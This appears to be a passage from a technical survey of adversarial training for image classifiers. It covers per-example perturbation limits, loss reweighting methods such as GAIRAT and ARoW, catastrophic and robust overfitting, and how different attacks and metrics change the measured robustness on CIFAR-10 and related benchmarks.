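Two other methods adjust each image's limit without searching for the boundary. In *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that a uniform limit forces large margins around images that naturally lie close to another class. They keep a limit εᵢ for each image and test whether the network withstands PGD at a slightly larger limit, εᵢ + γ. If it does, the limit grows by γ. If it withstands only εᵢ, the limit stays the same, and if it fails at εᵢ, the limit shrinks by γ. They average each new limit with the old one to smooth the changes.

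Suppose the linear example has a margin of 0.4, γ is 0.1, the limit starts at 0.25, and there is no smoothing. The network withstands an attack at 0.35, so the limit rises to 0.35. The next attack, at 0.45, crosses the boundary, so the limit stays at 0.35. The training example is then 0.05 short of the boundary, whereas MMA training would place it on the boundary. The margin theorems still give some support for placing examples short of the boundary.

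Balaji and colleagues report better clean accuracy and slightly lower robustness. In the MMA table, by contrast, the network with the largest cap lost a little clean accuracy and gained robustness at large limits.

Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, customise both the limit and the label. Each limit starts at zero and grows only when the network withstands a slightly stronger attack. As it grows, the label becomes less certain:

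ỹᵢ = (1 − cεᵢ) · yᵢ + cεᵢ · r

Here yᵢ is the original label, which gives the true class a probability of 1, r is a random set of class probabilities, and c controls how much the label is softened. With c = 10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the original label would keep about 69% of the weight. Softening the label addresses the worry that full confidence in the original label may no longer be justified when an image has been moved far towards another class.

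Cheng and colleagues report that their full method achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods. It changes the label as well as the perturbation limit, so the overall gain does not show how much giving each example its own perturbation size contributes. Label softening can also reduce the differences between logits, which makes some gradient attacks less effective.

### Weighting by the probability of the true class

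MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, keeps the fixed limit and changes the loss. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. With p_y for the probability of the true class, its loss for one image is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the altered image. The second increases when a wrong class has a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities change between the clean and altered images, as in TRADES. The last factor gives this change more weight when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class of the clean image.

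Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, take the weight from the altered image instead. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), uses

L(x, y) + 2λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x′))

where L is cross-entropy with a slightly softened label. Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 on the clean image and 0.2 on the altered one. MART multiplies the divergence by 0.1, because the clean prediction looks safe. ARoW multiplies it by 1.6, because the attack has succeeded. If the probability on the altered image were still 0.9, ARoW's multiplier would be only 0.2.

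This weight comes from an upper bound on the robust error. The bound adds the clean error to the share of images for which the attack changes the predicted label and leaves the true class with a probability below one half. Any successful attack on a correctly classified image meets both conditions, apart from exact ties. The second condition excludes some harmless cases, such as an attack that moves a misclassified image into its true class. With two classes, the bound equals the robust error. ARoW then replaces the second condition with the smooth quantity 2(1 − p_y(x′)), which is at least 1 whenever p_y(x′), the probability of the true class, is below one half.

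Both weights depend on the scale of the logits, so neither is a distance. ARoW's weight at least reflects the result of attacking the image, while MART's can be small for an image that is confidently classified but has a tiny margin.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) applies a weight like ARoW's to adversarial examples saved from earlier epochs. These examples stay fixed while the boundary moves, so many may now be on the correct side. The factor 1 − p_y(x′) gives little weight to saved examples that the current network classifies correctly and confidently, and more weight to those it still misclassifies.

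### Weighting by the number of steps to the boundary

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) tries to give more weight to images near the boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in a paper of that name. It runs PGD on each image and records κ, the number of steps before the predicted label first changes. In the form that Yang and colleagues give, the weight on the image's adversarial loss is

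w = ½ · [1 + tanh(5(1 − 2κ/T))]

where T is the maximum number of steps. If the attack never succeeds, κ equals T. With T = 10, the weight is 0.98 for an image that crosses after three steps, 0.5 after five and 0.02 after seven. For an image that never crosses, it is about 0.00005.

Early-stopped PGD uses the same step count to decide where the example ends up, while GAIRAT lets PGD continue and uses the count only to set the weight. An image close to the boundary can therefore receive both a full-length perturbation that goes far past it and a high weight.

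The step count is a rough measure of distance. With the step size and limit used in friendly adversarial training, pixel values can reach the limit in five steps. Any later crossing shows that PGD needed time to find the right direction, but GAIRAT counts it as a larger margin. If an attack goes the wrong way from the start and never succeeds, GAIRAT gives the image almost no weight, as if the margin were large.

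MAIL, from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), responds to this problem. Its developers objected that step counts take only a few values and depend on the path of the attack. They used a difference in probabilities instead, which for the altered image is

PM = p_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x′)

and set the weight, before normalising it, to 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − β))). The constants γ and β control how sharply the weight falls and where. With γ = 5 and β = 0, the weight is 0.92 at PM = −0.5, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.08 at PM = 0.5. Other versions use the clean image, or compare a probability on the clean image with one on the altered image.

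MAIL's measure is continuous rather than a count of steps, but it still depends on the scale of the logits and on which altered image the attack found.

### GAIRAT's robustness under other attacks

Yang and colleagues trained several of these methods three times each on CIFAR-10, using the same type of wide residual network. The table shows average accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD, and under AutoAttack.

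| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% | 2.5 |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% | 6.0 |
| GAIRAT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% | 20.9 |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% | 3.2 |

GAIRAT appears to be 9.8 points more robust than standard adversarial training under PGD, but it is 7.6 points less robust under AutoAttack. The PGD comparison ranks the two methods wrongly because the weighting has produced a network on which PGD misses many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, GAIRAT scored lower than standard adversarial training under both attacks, with 30.55% against 32.27% under PGD and 24.19% against 28.66% under AutoAttack.

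Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues had already exposed the problem with a simpler attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021). They multiplied the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the loss for PGD. This scaling doesn't change the network's predictions or its decision boundary, but the resulting attack reduced the accuracy of a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10 from about 55% to 44%. They concluded that reweighting the examples' losses biases the model towards certain images and makes it vulnerable to attacks that scale the logits.

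The gradient of cross-entropy shows how scaling can help the attack:

∇ₓL = Σ over j ≠ y of p_j · (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

Each wrong class pulls the image in its own direction, with a strength equal to its probability. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, its closest rival has 0.6, and the other eight classes have 0. The rival then has only 19% of the wrong classes' total probability, so most of the pull is towards classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the rival's share to 98%, so PGD moves the image mainly towards the class that is easiest to reach. Taking the sign of the gradient without scaling the logits would not have this effect, because it removes the gradient's size but keeps the mixture of directions.

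GAIRAT may produce such flat probabilities because it gives almost no weight to images on which the attack fails. Once an image survives every step of the training attack, training does little to make the network more confident about the altered version. It also doesn't correct for attacks that failed only because the gradient pointed the wrong way. MMA training without a clean loss had a similar weakness, since a bad search direction could remove an image from the adversarial batch. In both methods, a weak attack affects which images training focuses on as well as the adversarial examples themselves.

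MART shows the same pattern more mildly, with a small gain under PGD and a loss of 2.1 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, however, it beat standard training by 1.0 point under AutoAttack. MAIL did not solve the problem on CIFAR-10 either. In a later table of published results, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.6%, compared with 37.7% for GAIRAT.

Under AutoAttack, ARoW beat TRADES by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, and it had higher clean accuracy on both. Weighting by vulnerability is thus compatible with real robustness. Unlike GAIRAT, ARoW always trains on the clean image at full weight, so no image effectively disappears from the loss. It is uncertain how much the weighting helps, because ARoW also softens the labels, which TRADES does not.

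### Attacking only the images near the boundary

If small-margin images matter most, training could save time by attacking only those. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, tested this by attacking a quarter of each batch. They chose the images at random, with a probability proportional to

1 / (|m(x)| + a small constant)

where m(x) is the logit margin of the clean image. An image with a logit margin of 0.5 is therefore about ten times as likely to come up in a single draw as one with a logit margin of 5. Because the formula uses the absolute value, it also favours misclassified images that are nearly right. For the first two epochs, the method chooses images uniformly, since the network's early scores are unreliable.

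The loss adds the average over the attacked images to a weighted average over all the clean images. Only a quarter of the batch is attacked, so each attacked image counts four times as much in the first average as it would in an average over the whole batch. The method therefore varies both perturbation size and weight, leaving three quarters of the images unperturbed and giving the rest the full perturbation limit and more weight.

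Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and tested it with 40-step PGD.

| Images attacked during training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, chosen uniformly | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, chosen by small logit margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, chosen by gradient direction | 73.48% | 32.19% |

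Selecting by logit margin gave ten points more robustness than selecting uniformly and slightly more than attacking every image. The differences were much smaller on MNIST, where selecting by margin gave 91.25%, attacking every image gave 91.14% and selecting uniformly gave 88.98%.

The ten-point advantage may be partly due to poorly tuned baselines, because several of the CIFAR-10 figures are unusual. In another 2026 comparison, standard PGD training of a ResNet-18 reached 50.34% under 100-step PGD, 12 points more than the baseline here, even though the baseline faced a shorter attack. The network with no adversarial training kept 11.55% accuracy, which suggests a weak test, since such networks normally have almost none at this perturbation limit. Uniform selection also gave lower clean accuracy than attacking every image, despite training on more clean images.

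Training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a reduction of 22%, although Ye and colleagues describe it as nearly a factor of two. They report no AutoAttack results. After GAIRAT, a two-point gain under PGD is not enough to show that concentrating on small margins preserves robustness.

### Weakening the perturbations near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robust Alignment*. (They are neither the Wang group behind dynamic training and MART nor the team that tested data selection.) They point out that researchers disagree about how to treat images near the boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL give these images more weight, while MMA training and helper-based training weaken their perturbations or limit their margins.

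To test how much such images matter, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They defined a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify under an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. They then reduced the perturbations to 0.8/255 or zero on either the boundary images or the remaining correctly classified images, and kept the other group at full strength.

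Weakening the attack on boundary images hardly changed the final robustness, while weakening it on the other images reduced robustness considerably. Using a small perturbation on the boundary images also improved clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the weights or perturbation sizes of certain boundary images does little to improve robustness.

Part of the explanation may be that robust accuracy doesn't change when a margin grows but stays below the test limit. An image with a margin below 0.8/255 counts as robust at 8/255 only if its margin grows more than tenfold. Testing at smaller limits, or measuring the margins directly, might show an effect that doesn't appear in robust accuracy at 8/255.

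The group is probably also small. In the PGD network that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255, clean accuracy was 85.1% and accuracy at 4/255 was 67.7%, so about 17% of the test images had estimated margins between zero and 4/255. If these margins were evenly spread, only about 3.5% of the images would lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary. This is a rough estimate based on a different network and on test images, but it suggests the experiment changed the perturbations on only a few images in each batch.

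Wang and colleagues built a training method on this result. It limits perturbations of boundary images to a tenth of the usual maximum and adds a term that encourages the network's output to change gradually between altered versions of an image. Compared with PGD training on a ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. The added term contributes to these gains, so they do not measure the benefit of smaller perturbations alone.

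### Whether the two results conflict

"Near the boundary" refers to different sets of images in the two experiments. Wang and colleagues include only correctly classified images within a fixed distance of the boundary in image space, as measured by an attack. Ye and colleagues use a difference of scores to select a quarter of each batch, which can include misclassified images. If only a few per cent of images lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary, most of the images Ye and colleagues attack must be either misclassified or in the group that Wang and colleagues found important for robustness.

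Wang and colleagues weaken the attack on every image in a group while it belongs to that group, whereas Ye and colleagues randomly reselect which images to attack each time, so an image with a fairly large margin is still occasionally attacked at full strength. Ye and colleagues also give every attacked image extra weight, which may make up for attacking fewer of them.

Both results could therefore be right. Images with moderately small margins may contribute most to robustness at 8/255, while those almost on the boundary contribute little because they rarely become robust at that distance. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly. To do so, one could repeat the selection by logit margin without the images that an attack of 0.8/255 can flip, then evaluate the trained networks with AutoAttack.

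Wang and colleagues' finding fits GAIRAT's poor results better than the idea behind GAIRAT. GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images that the network still classifies correctly after the training attack. These images belong to the group whose perturbations Wang and colleagues could not weaken without losing robustness. Reducing an image's weight differs from shortening its perturbation, but either change can leave the network with too little training on images that it could learn to classify correctly under attack.

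## Why can robustness collapse even when examples reach the perturbation limit?

GAIRAT showed that training can go wrong when PGD misses errors close to an image. Single-step FGSM training can fail for the same reason, but much more severely. The network may lose all its robustness within an epoch, even though every training example still lies at the full distance ε. PGD training has a slower problem, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images while declining on new ones.

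### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM makes training fast because it needs only one gradient to produce each example. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. The FGSM network had 85.18% clean accuracy, but a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

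In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the same kind of training on test images. Until about epoch 23, FGSM worked well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the model look twice as robust.

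Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, so the network has adapted to the attack used in training and not just to particular images.

For example, suppose the logit margin at distance t along the FGSM step is 1 − 5t + 5t², with ε = 1.

| Distance t | Logit margin | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | right |
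| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.66 | right |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.83 | wrong |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.66 | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | right |

At the clean image the slope is −5, so a linear approximation predicts a logit margin of −4 at the end of the step. The actual margin there is 1, because the path from the clean image crosses the decision boundary at 0.28 and crosses back at 0.72. The loss at the end point is as low as at the clean image, which gives training little to correct, and training never uses a point from the misclassified stretch. PGD with steps of 0.25 would reach 0.5, inside that stretch, and stay there because the slope is zero.

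With a linear classifier, a correct prediction after a full-length FGSM step means the margin exceeds ε. Here the margin is only 0.28. The training example is on the correct side of the boundary, but a misclassified region lies between it and the original image.

Collapsed networks show signs of the same pattern. When Wong and colleagues attacked one with PGD, the changes to pixel values tended to lie between zero and the limit, while on a robust network they were mostly near the limit. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) measured the perturbations from a different multi-step attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were large when the network was most robust, at epoch 15, and shrank as the collapse began at around epoch 23. They also shrank under a two-step version of the attack, even though it succeeded on only 16% of images. *Stable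 and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes networks that withstand the largest perturbation but not smaller ones, a pattern that Kim and colleagues (2021) called decision boundary distortion.

### Why the single step fails

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples were too uniform. Starting from the clean image, FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the examples lie at corners of the allowed region and the network never trains on the region's interior. If they were right, a random start would fix this by spreading the examples out.

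Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training networks on ten-step PGD examples after setting the change in each pixel value to +ε or −ε, so that this training also used only corners. Over five runs, the networks averaged 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. Examples at the limit are therefore enough for robustness if the attack finds a corner where the loss is high. A single gradient at the clean image no longer identifies such a corner once the loss becomes strongly curved.

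The curvature of the loss was measured by comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation limit. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that were responsible.

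### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues trained all their networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and their results show how much the starting point and the step size matter for robustness.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, halted before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
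| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A step of 16/255 is twice the limit, so it takes every pixel value to the limit wherever it starts, and the collapse returns. With a step of 10/255, 37.5% of the values stop short. The L∞ length is still almost exactly ε, but the L2 length is smaller. For d pixel values and step size α, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the average L2 length is at most

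√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For α = 1.25ε this is 89% of the full FGSM length, about the same as an ordinary FGSM step of 7/255. They argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. To check, they trained with a step of 7/255 and no random start. With all three runs stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.35% for the 7/255 step, 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step.

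Shortening the perturbation with a random start delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. FGSM training with a random start worked up to a limit of 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. The collapse also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

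One ImageNet result does not fit the explanation based on perturbation length. At a limit of 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while ordinary FGSM, which uses longer perturbations, reached 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat this computationally demanding experiment with different random seeds, so the collapse may have been due to an unlucky run.

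### Searching along the step or calling in PGD

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to search for a suitable step size for each image, according to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). In the one-dimensional example, any step between 0.28 and 0.72 would expose the error. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that this method benefits from larger training limits, unlike FGSM with or without a random start, but is less robust than the paper's own method.

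The best step size probably differs between images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that, as the step size grew, robustness collapsed first on images with large gradients.

Another approach is to let the collapse begin and then repair it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used FGSM without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse appeared. The network lost and regained its robustness several times, and ended up robust. Training that used FGSM with a random start but no PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Occasional examples from inside the misclassified region therefore seem enough to correct the boundary.

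### Keeping the gradient consistent

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, keeps the full FGSM step and changes the network instead. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

where η is a random change within the limit and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is −5 at the start and +5 at the end, so the penalty would discourage exactly this shape. The table shows averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, with the same limit for training and testing.

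| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both limits without shortening the perturbations. Two-step PGD training was more robust at 8/255, but some of its runs also collapsed at 16/255, so the problem is not limited to FGSM. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign was still more accurate than FGSM with a random start at 8/255 (44.54% against 42.80%). At 16/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.56%, eight points below its accuracy under the PGD attack.

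The penalty makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halves the training time and works better. They then dropped the alignment and kept only random noise on the image.

GradAlign and the random start are still used as baselines. *SORA* (2026), a paper on attacks for fast adversarial training, specifies settings for both and fixes GradAlign's λ at 0.2 for every dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 2.0 for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 2.5 for SVHN at 8/255. Using 0.2 throughout could therefore make GradAlign look weaker than it is on some datasets.

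### Robust overfitting

A better attack does not prevent the second failure, robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran PGD training for longer than usual and tested the networks after every epoch. Robust accuracy on test images rose sharply when they first cut the learning rate, then declined for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising.

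| Dataset and limit | PGD accuracy at best epoch | PGD accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In the L∞ experiment, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it did not reveal the collapse. Testing on the training images would not have revealed it either, but a few PGD steps on one training batch are enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training can also suffer from robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. With a step of 7/255, which avoided the collapse, accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

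The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using 1,000 held-out training images and reached 53.1% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, close to the 53.3% they got by choosing on the test set. Weight penalties and two common kinds of data augmentation did no better on their own. Combining early stopping with extra images labelled by another network raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

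The point at which training stops can affect robustness more than where the method places its examples. Using the same architecture and 20-step attack as the published TRADES result, Rice and colleagues found that PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under attack at its best epoch, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell to 49.4% under a slightly stronger attack. The 45.80% baseline quoted for friendly adversarial training may therefore have been low partly because of its training schedule.

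### Where training examples lie late in a run

As robust accuracy on the training set rises, fewer PGD examples end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) reports that late in PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, more than 40% of the training images had a loss below 0.5. If this is the loss on the attacked images, the network gave the true class a probability of more than 60% on each of them, so those examples were on the correct side by some margin.

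Late in training, stopping the attack early or using a minimum-norm attack with the same limit therefore shortens fewer perturbations. But the network still misclassifies more than half of the PGD examples made from test images.

Researchers disagree about why robustness collapses. Hameed and Buesser describe two explanations, memorisation of high-loss examples and continued training on low-loss ones. Temporal ensembling addresses the first by penalising the network when its probabilities move away from a running average over earlier epochs, which discourages overconfidence. Weight perturbation addresses the second by temporarily altering the weights to raise the loss on examples where it is already low. With weight perturbation, only about 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5.

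### Boundary examples in place of clean images

Both remedies can reduce clean accuracy. Adding a loss on clean images restores that accuracy but reduces robustness. As a compromise, Hameed and Buesser save the first point that the network misclassifies during PGD, which lies at most one step past the boundary, and train on both that point and the final PGD example. Saving the point requires one extra forward pass. They do not specify what to use when PGD never finds a misclassified point.

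The extra term contains the cross-entropy at the saved point and the temporal ensembling penalty. For comparison, the same term was also computed on the clean image. The table gives CIFAR-10 averages over five runs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first three columns are for the best epoch, chosen by test accuracy.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
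| PGD | 82.03% | 52.64% | 48.04% | 42.64% |
| Ensembling | 82.11% | 55.69% | 49.99% | 48.95% |
| Ensembling, boundary points | 83.99% | 55.26% | 50.17% | 48.80% |
| Ensembling, clean images | 85.62% | 54.83% | 50.09% | 48.81% |
| Both remedies | 81.06% | 58.48% | 50.67% | 50.46% |
| Both remedies, boundary points | 83.71% | 59.20% | 50.38% | 50.30% |
| Both remedies, clean images | 86.17% | 55.37% | 48.13% | 46.84% |

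With ensembling alone on CIFAR-10, boundary points and clean images gave the same accuracy under AutoAttack, but clean images gave 1.6 points more clean accuracy. With both remedies, boundary points gave 2.5 points less clean accuracy than clean images, but 2.3 points more accuracy under AutoAttack at the best epoch and 3.5 points more at the end of training.

The results on CIFAR-100 were similar. With both remedies, boundary points gave 62.50% clean accuracy and 26.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.38% and 24.00% for clean images. The comparison is direct because only the input to the extra loss term changes. A point near the boundary seems to be a middle option between a clean image and a full PGD example, and its usefulness depends on what else is in the loss.

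### Margins away from the training images

Adversarial training enlarges margins around the images it uses, but a test image may lie some distance from all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined how this distance affects robustness in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They attacked PGD-trained networks with an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For each test image, they averaged the distances to its five nearest training images, measured in a network's internal features. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack tended to succeed more often on test images further from the training set.

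That is a correlation, and unusual images may be harder to classify for other reasons. In their second experiment, they changed the images directly. They multiplied each pixel value, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, by α and added β, which lowers the contrast and can turn a black background grey. They then looked for adversarial examples of the changed digits. Because lower contrast may make a digit easier to attack, they also ran a stricter test that counted only perturbations shorter than αε.

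| MNIST images | Accuracy before attack | Attack success within 0.3 | Attack success within 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| α = 0.9, β = 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| α = 0.9, β = 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The network classified the changed digits as accurately as the originals, but most of their margins had become much smaller. In the third row, the attack succeeded within 0.27 on 82.5% of the correctly classified changed digits, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals within 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised the attack's success rate from 6.40% to 55.95% under the stricter test.

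Large margins on familiar images therefore may not carry over to images that look almost the same to a person. The experiment does not show that distance from the training set causes this failure. By Zhang and colleagues' feature distance, digits transformed with α = 0.7 and β = 0 were about as far from the training set as the originals. Either the measure does not capture the relevant difference, or the network depends on something specific to MNIST, such as its nearly pure black backgrounds.

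## Do the reported robustness gains hold under stronger attacks?

Most of the results so far come from the groups that proposed the methods, and each group chose its own attacks and measure of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 defended networks with one fixed set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The network from MMA training lost 5.7 points and the standard PGD network lost 3.0, so the choice of test can change which of two training methods looks better.

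### Average length and accuracy at one limit

Papers on minimum-norm attacks often measure robustness by the average length of the shortest successful perturbation, which estimates the mean margin. Papers on PGD training usually report robust accuracy at one perturbation limit, the share of test images whose margin exceeds that limit. The two measures can rank networks differently. For example, two networks could have the following L∞ margins on five test images, in steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

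| Network | Margins | Mean | Median | Robust accuracy at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 8 | 9 | 80% |
| B | 2, 6, 7, 15, 20 | 10 | 7 | 40% |

B's mean margin is 25% larger than A's, but its robust accuracy at a test limit of 8 is half of A's. At a test limit of 12, B has the higher robust accuracy, at 40% compared with 0% for A.

Training on boundary points can keep enlarging an image's margin well past the perturbation limit used in testing. MMA training used caps of up to 32/255, and SuperDeepFool training allowed L2 perturbations of up to 2.6, so measuring robustness by the average perturbation length needed to fool a network tends to favour both. Measuring accuracy at a single limit favours PGD training at that same limit. The two measures gave different results for the SuperDeepFool and DDN networks. Most attacks needed much longer perturbations to fool the SuperDeepFool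 network, but the two were almost equally accurate under AutoAttack. Reporting accuracy at several limits, as Ding and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem because it shows how the margins are distributed.

### Robustness gain with and without gradients

The average length of the perturbation needed to fool a network also depends on what the attacker can see. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) define the robustness gain as the L2 length needed to fool an adversarially trained network, divided by the length needed to fool an ordinary one. They compared two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Over 1,000 images, DeepFool, a white-box attack (one that can compute the network's gradients), needed a length of 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, a gain of about 17.

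Rahmati and colleagues then ran three decision-based attacks, which use only the model's predicted label, on 300 images. Two of them, HSJA and GeoDA, find a point on the boundary, estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary from the labels of nearby points, and use that direction to shorten the perturbation. The third, the boundary attack, takes random steps along the boundary. The robustness gain was generally lower than for DeepFool, and it rose as the attacker made more queries. They plot these gains but don't list the numbers.

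They attribute the lower gain to the flatter boundary that adversarial training produces, since a direction estimated at one point of a flat boundary also holds at other points. One of their comparisons supports this. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, needed perturbations about as long as HSJA's on the ordinary network, but much shorter than HSJA's on the adversarially trained network. DeepFool also needed a median of two iterations on the adversarially trained network, compared with four on the ordinary one.

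A trained network can have a low gain and still be hard to attack without gradients. If a decision-based attack with few queries needed a perturbation of length 5 on the ordinary network and 20 on the trained one, the gain would be 4, even though 20 is far longer than DeepFool's 3.618. The ratio is low partly because the attack does badly on the ordinary network too. In the experiment, all three attacks still needed longer perturbations on the trained network. The figure of 17 may also be too high, because DeepFool overestimated the margins of PGD-trained networks by a factor of two or more on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

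Rahmati and colleagues did not compare ways of placing training examples. SuperDeepFool training gave even lower curvature than DDN training, so it might give decision-based attacks a further advantage, but nobody seems to have measured this.

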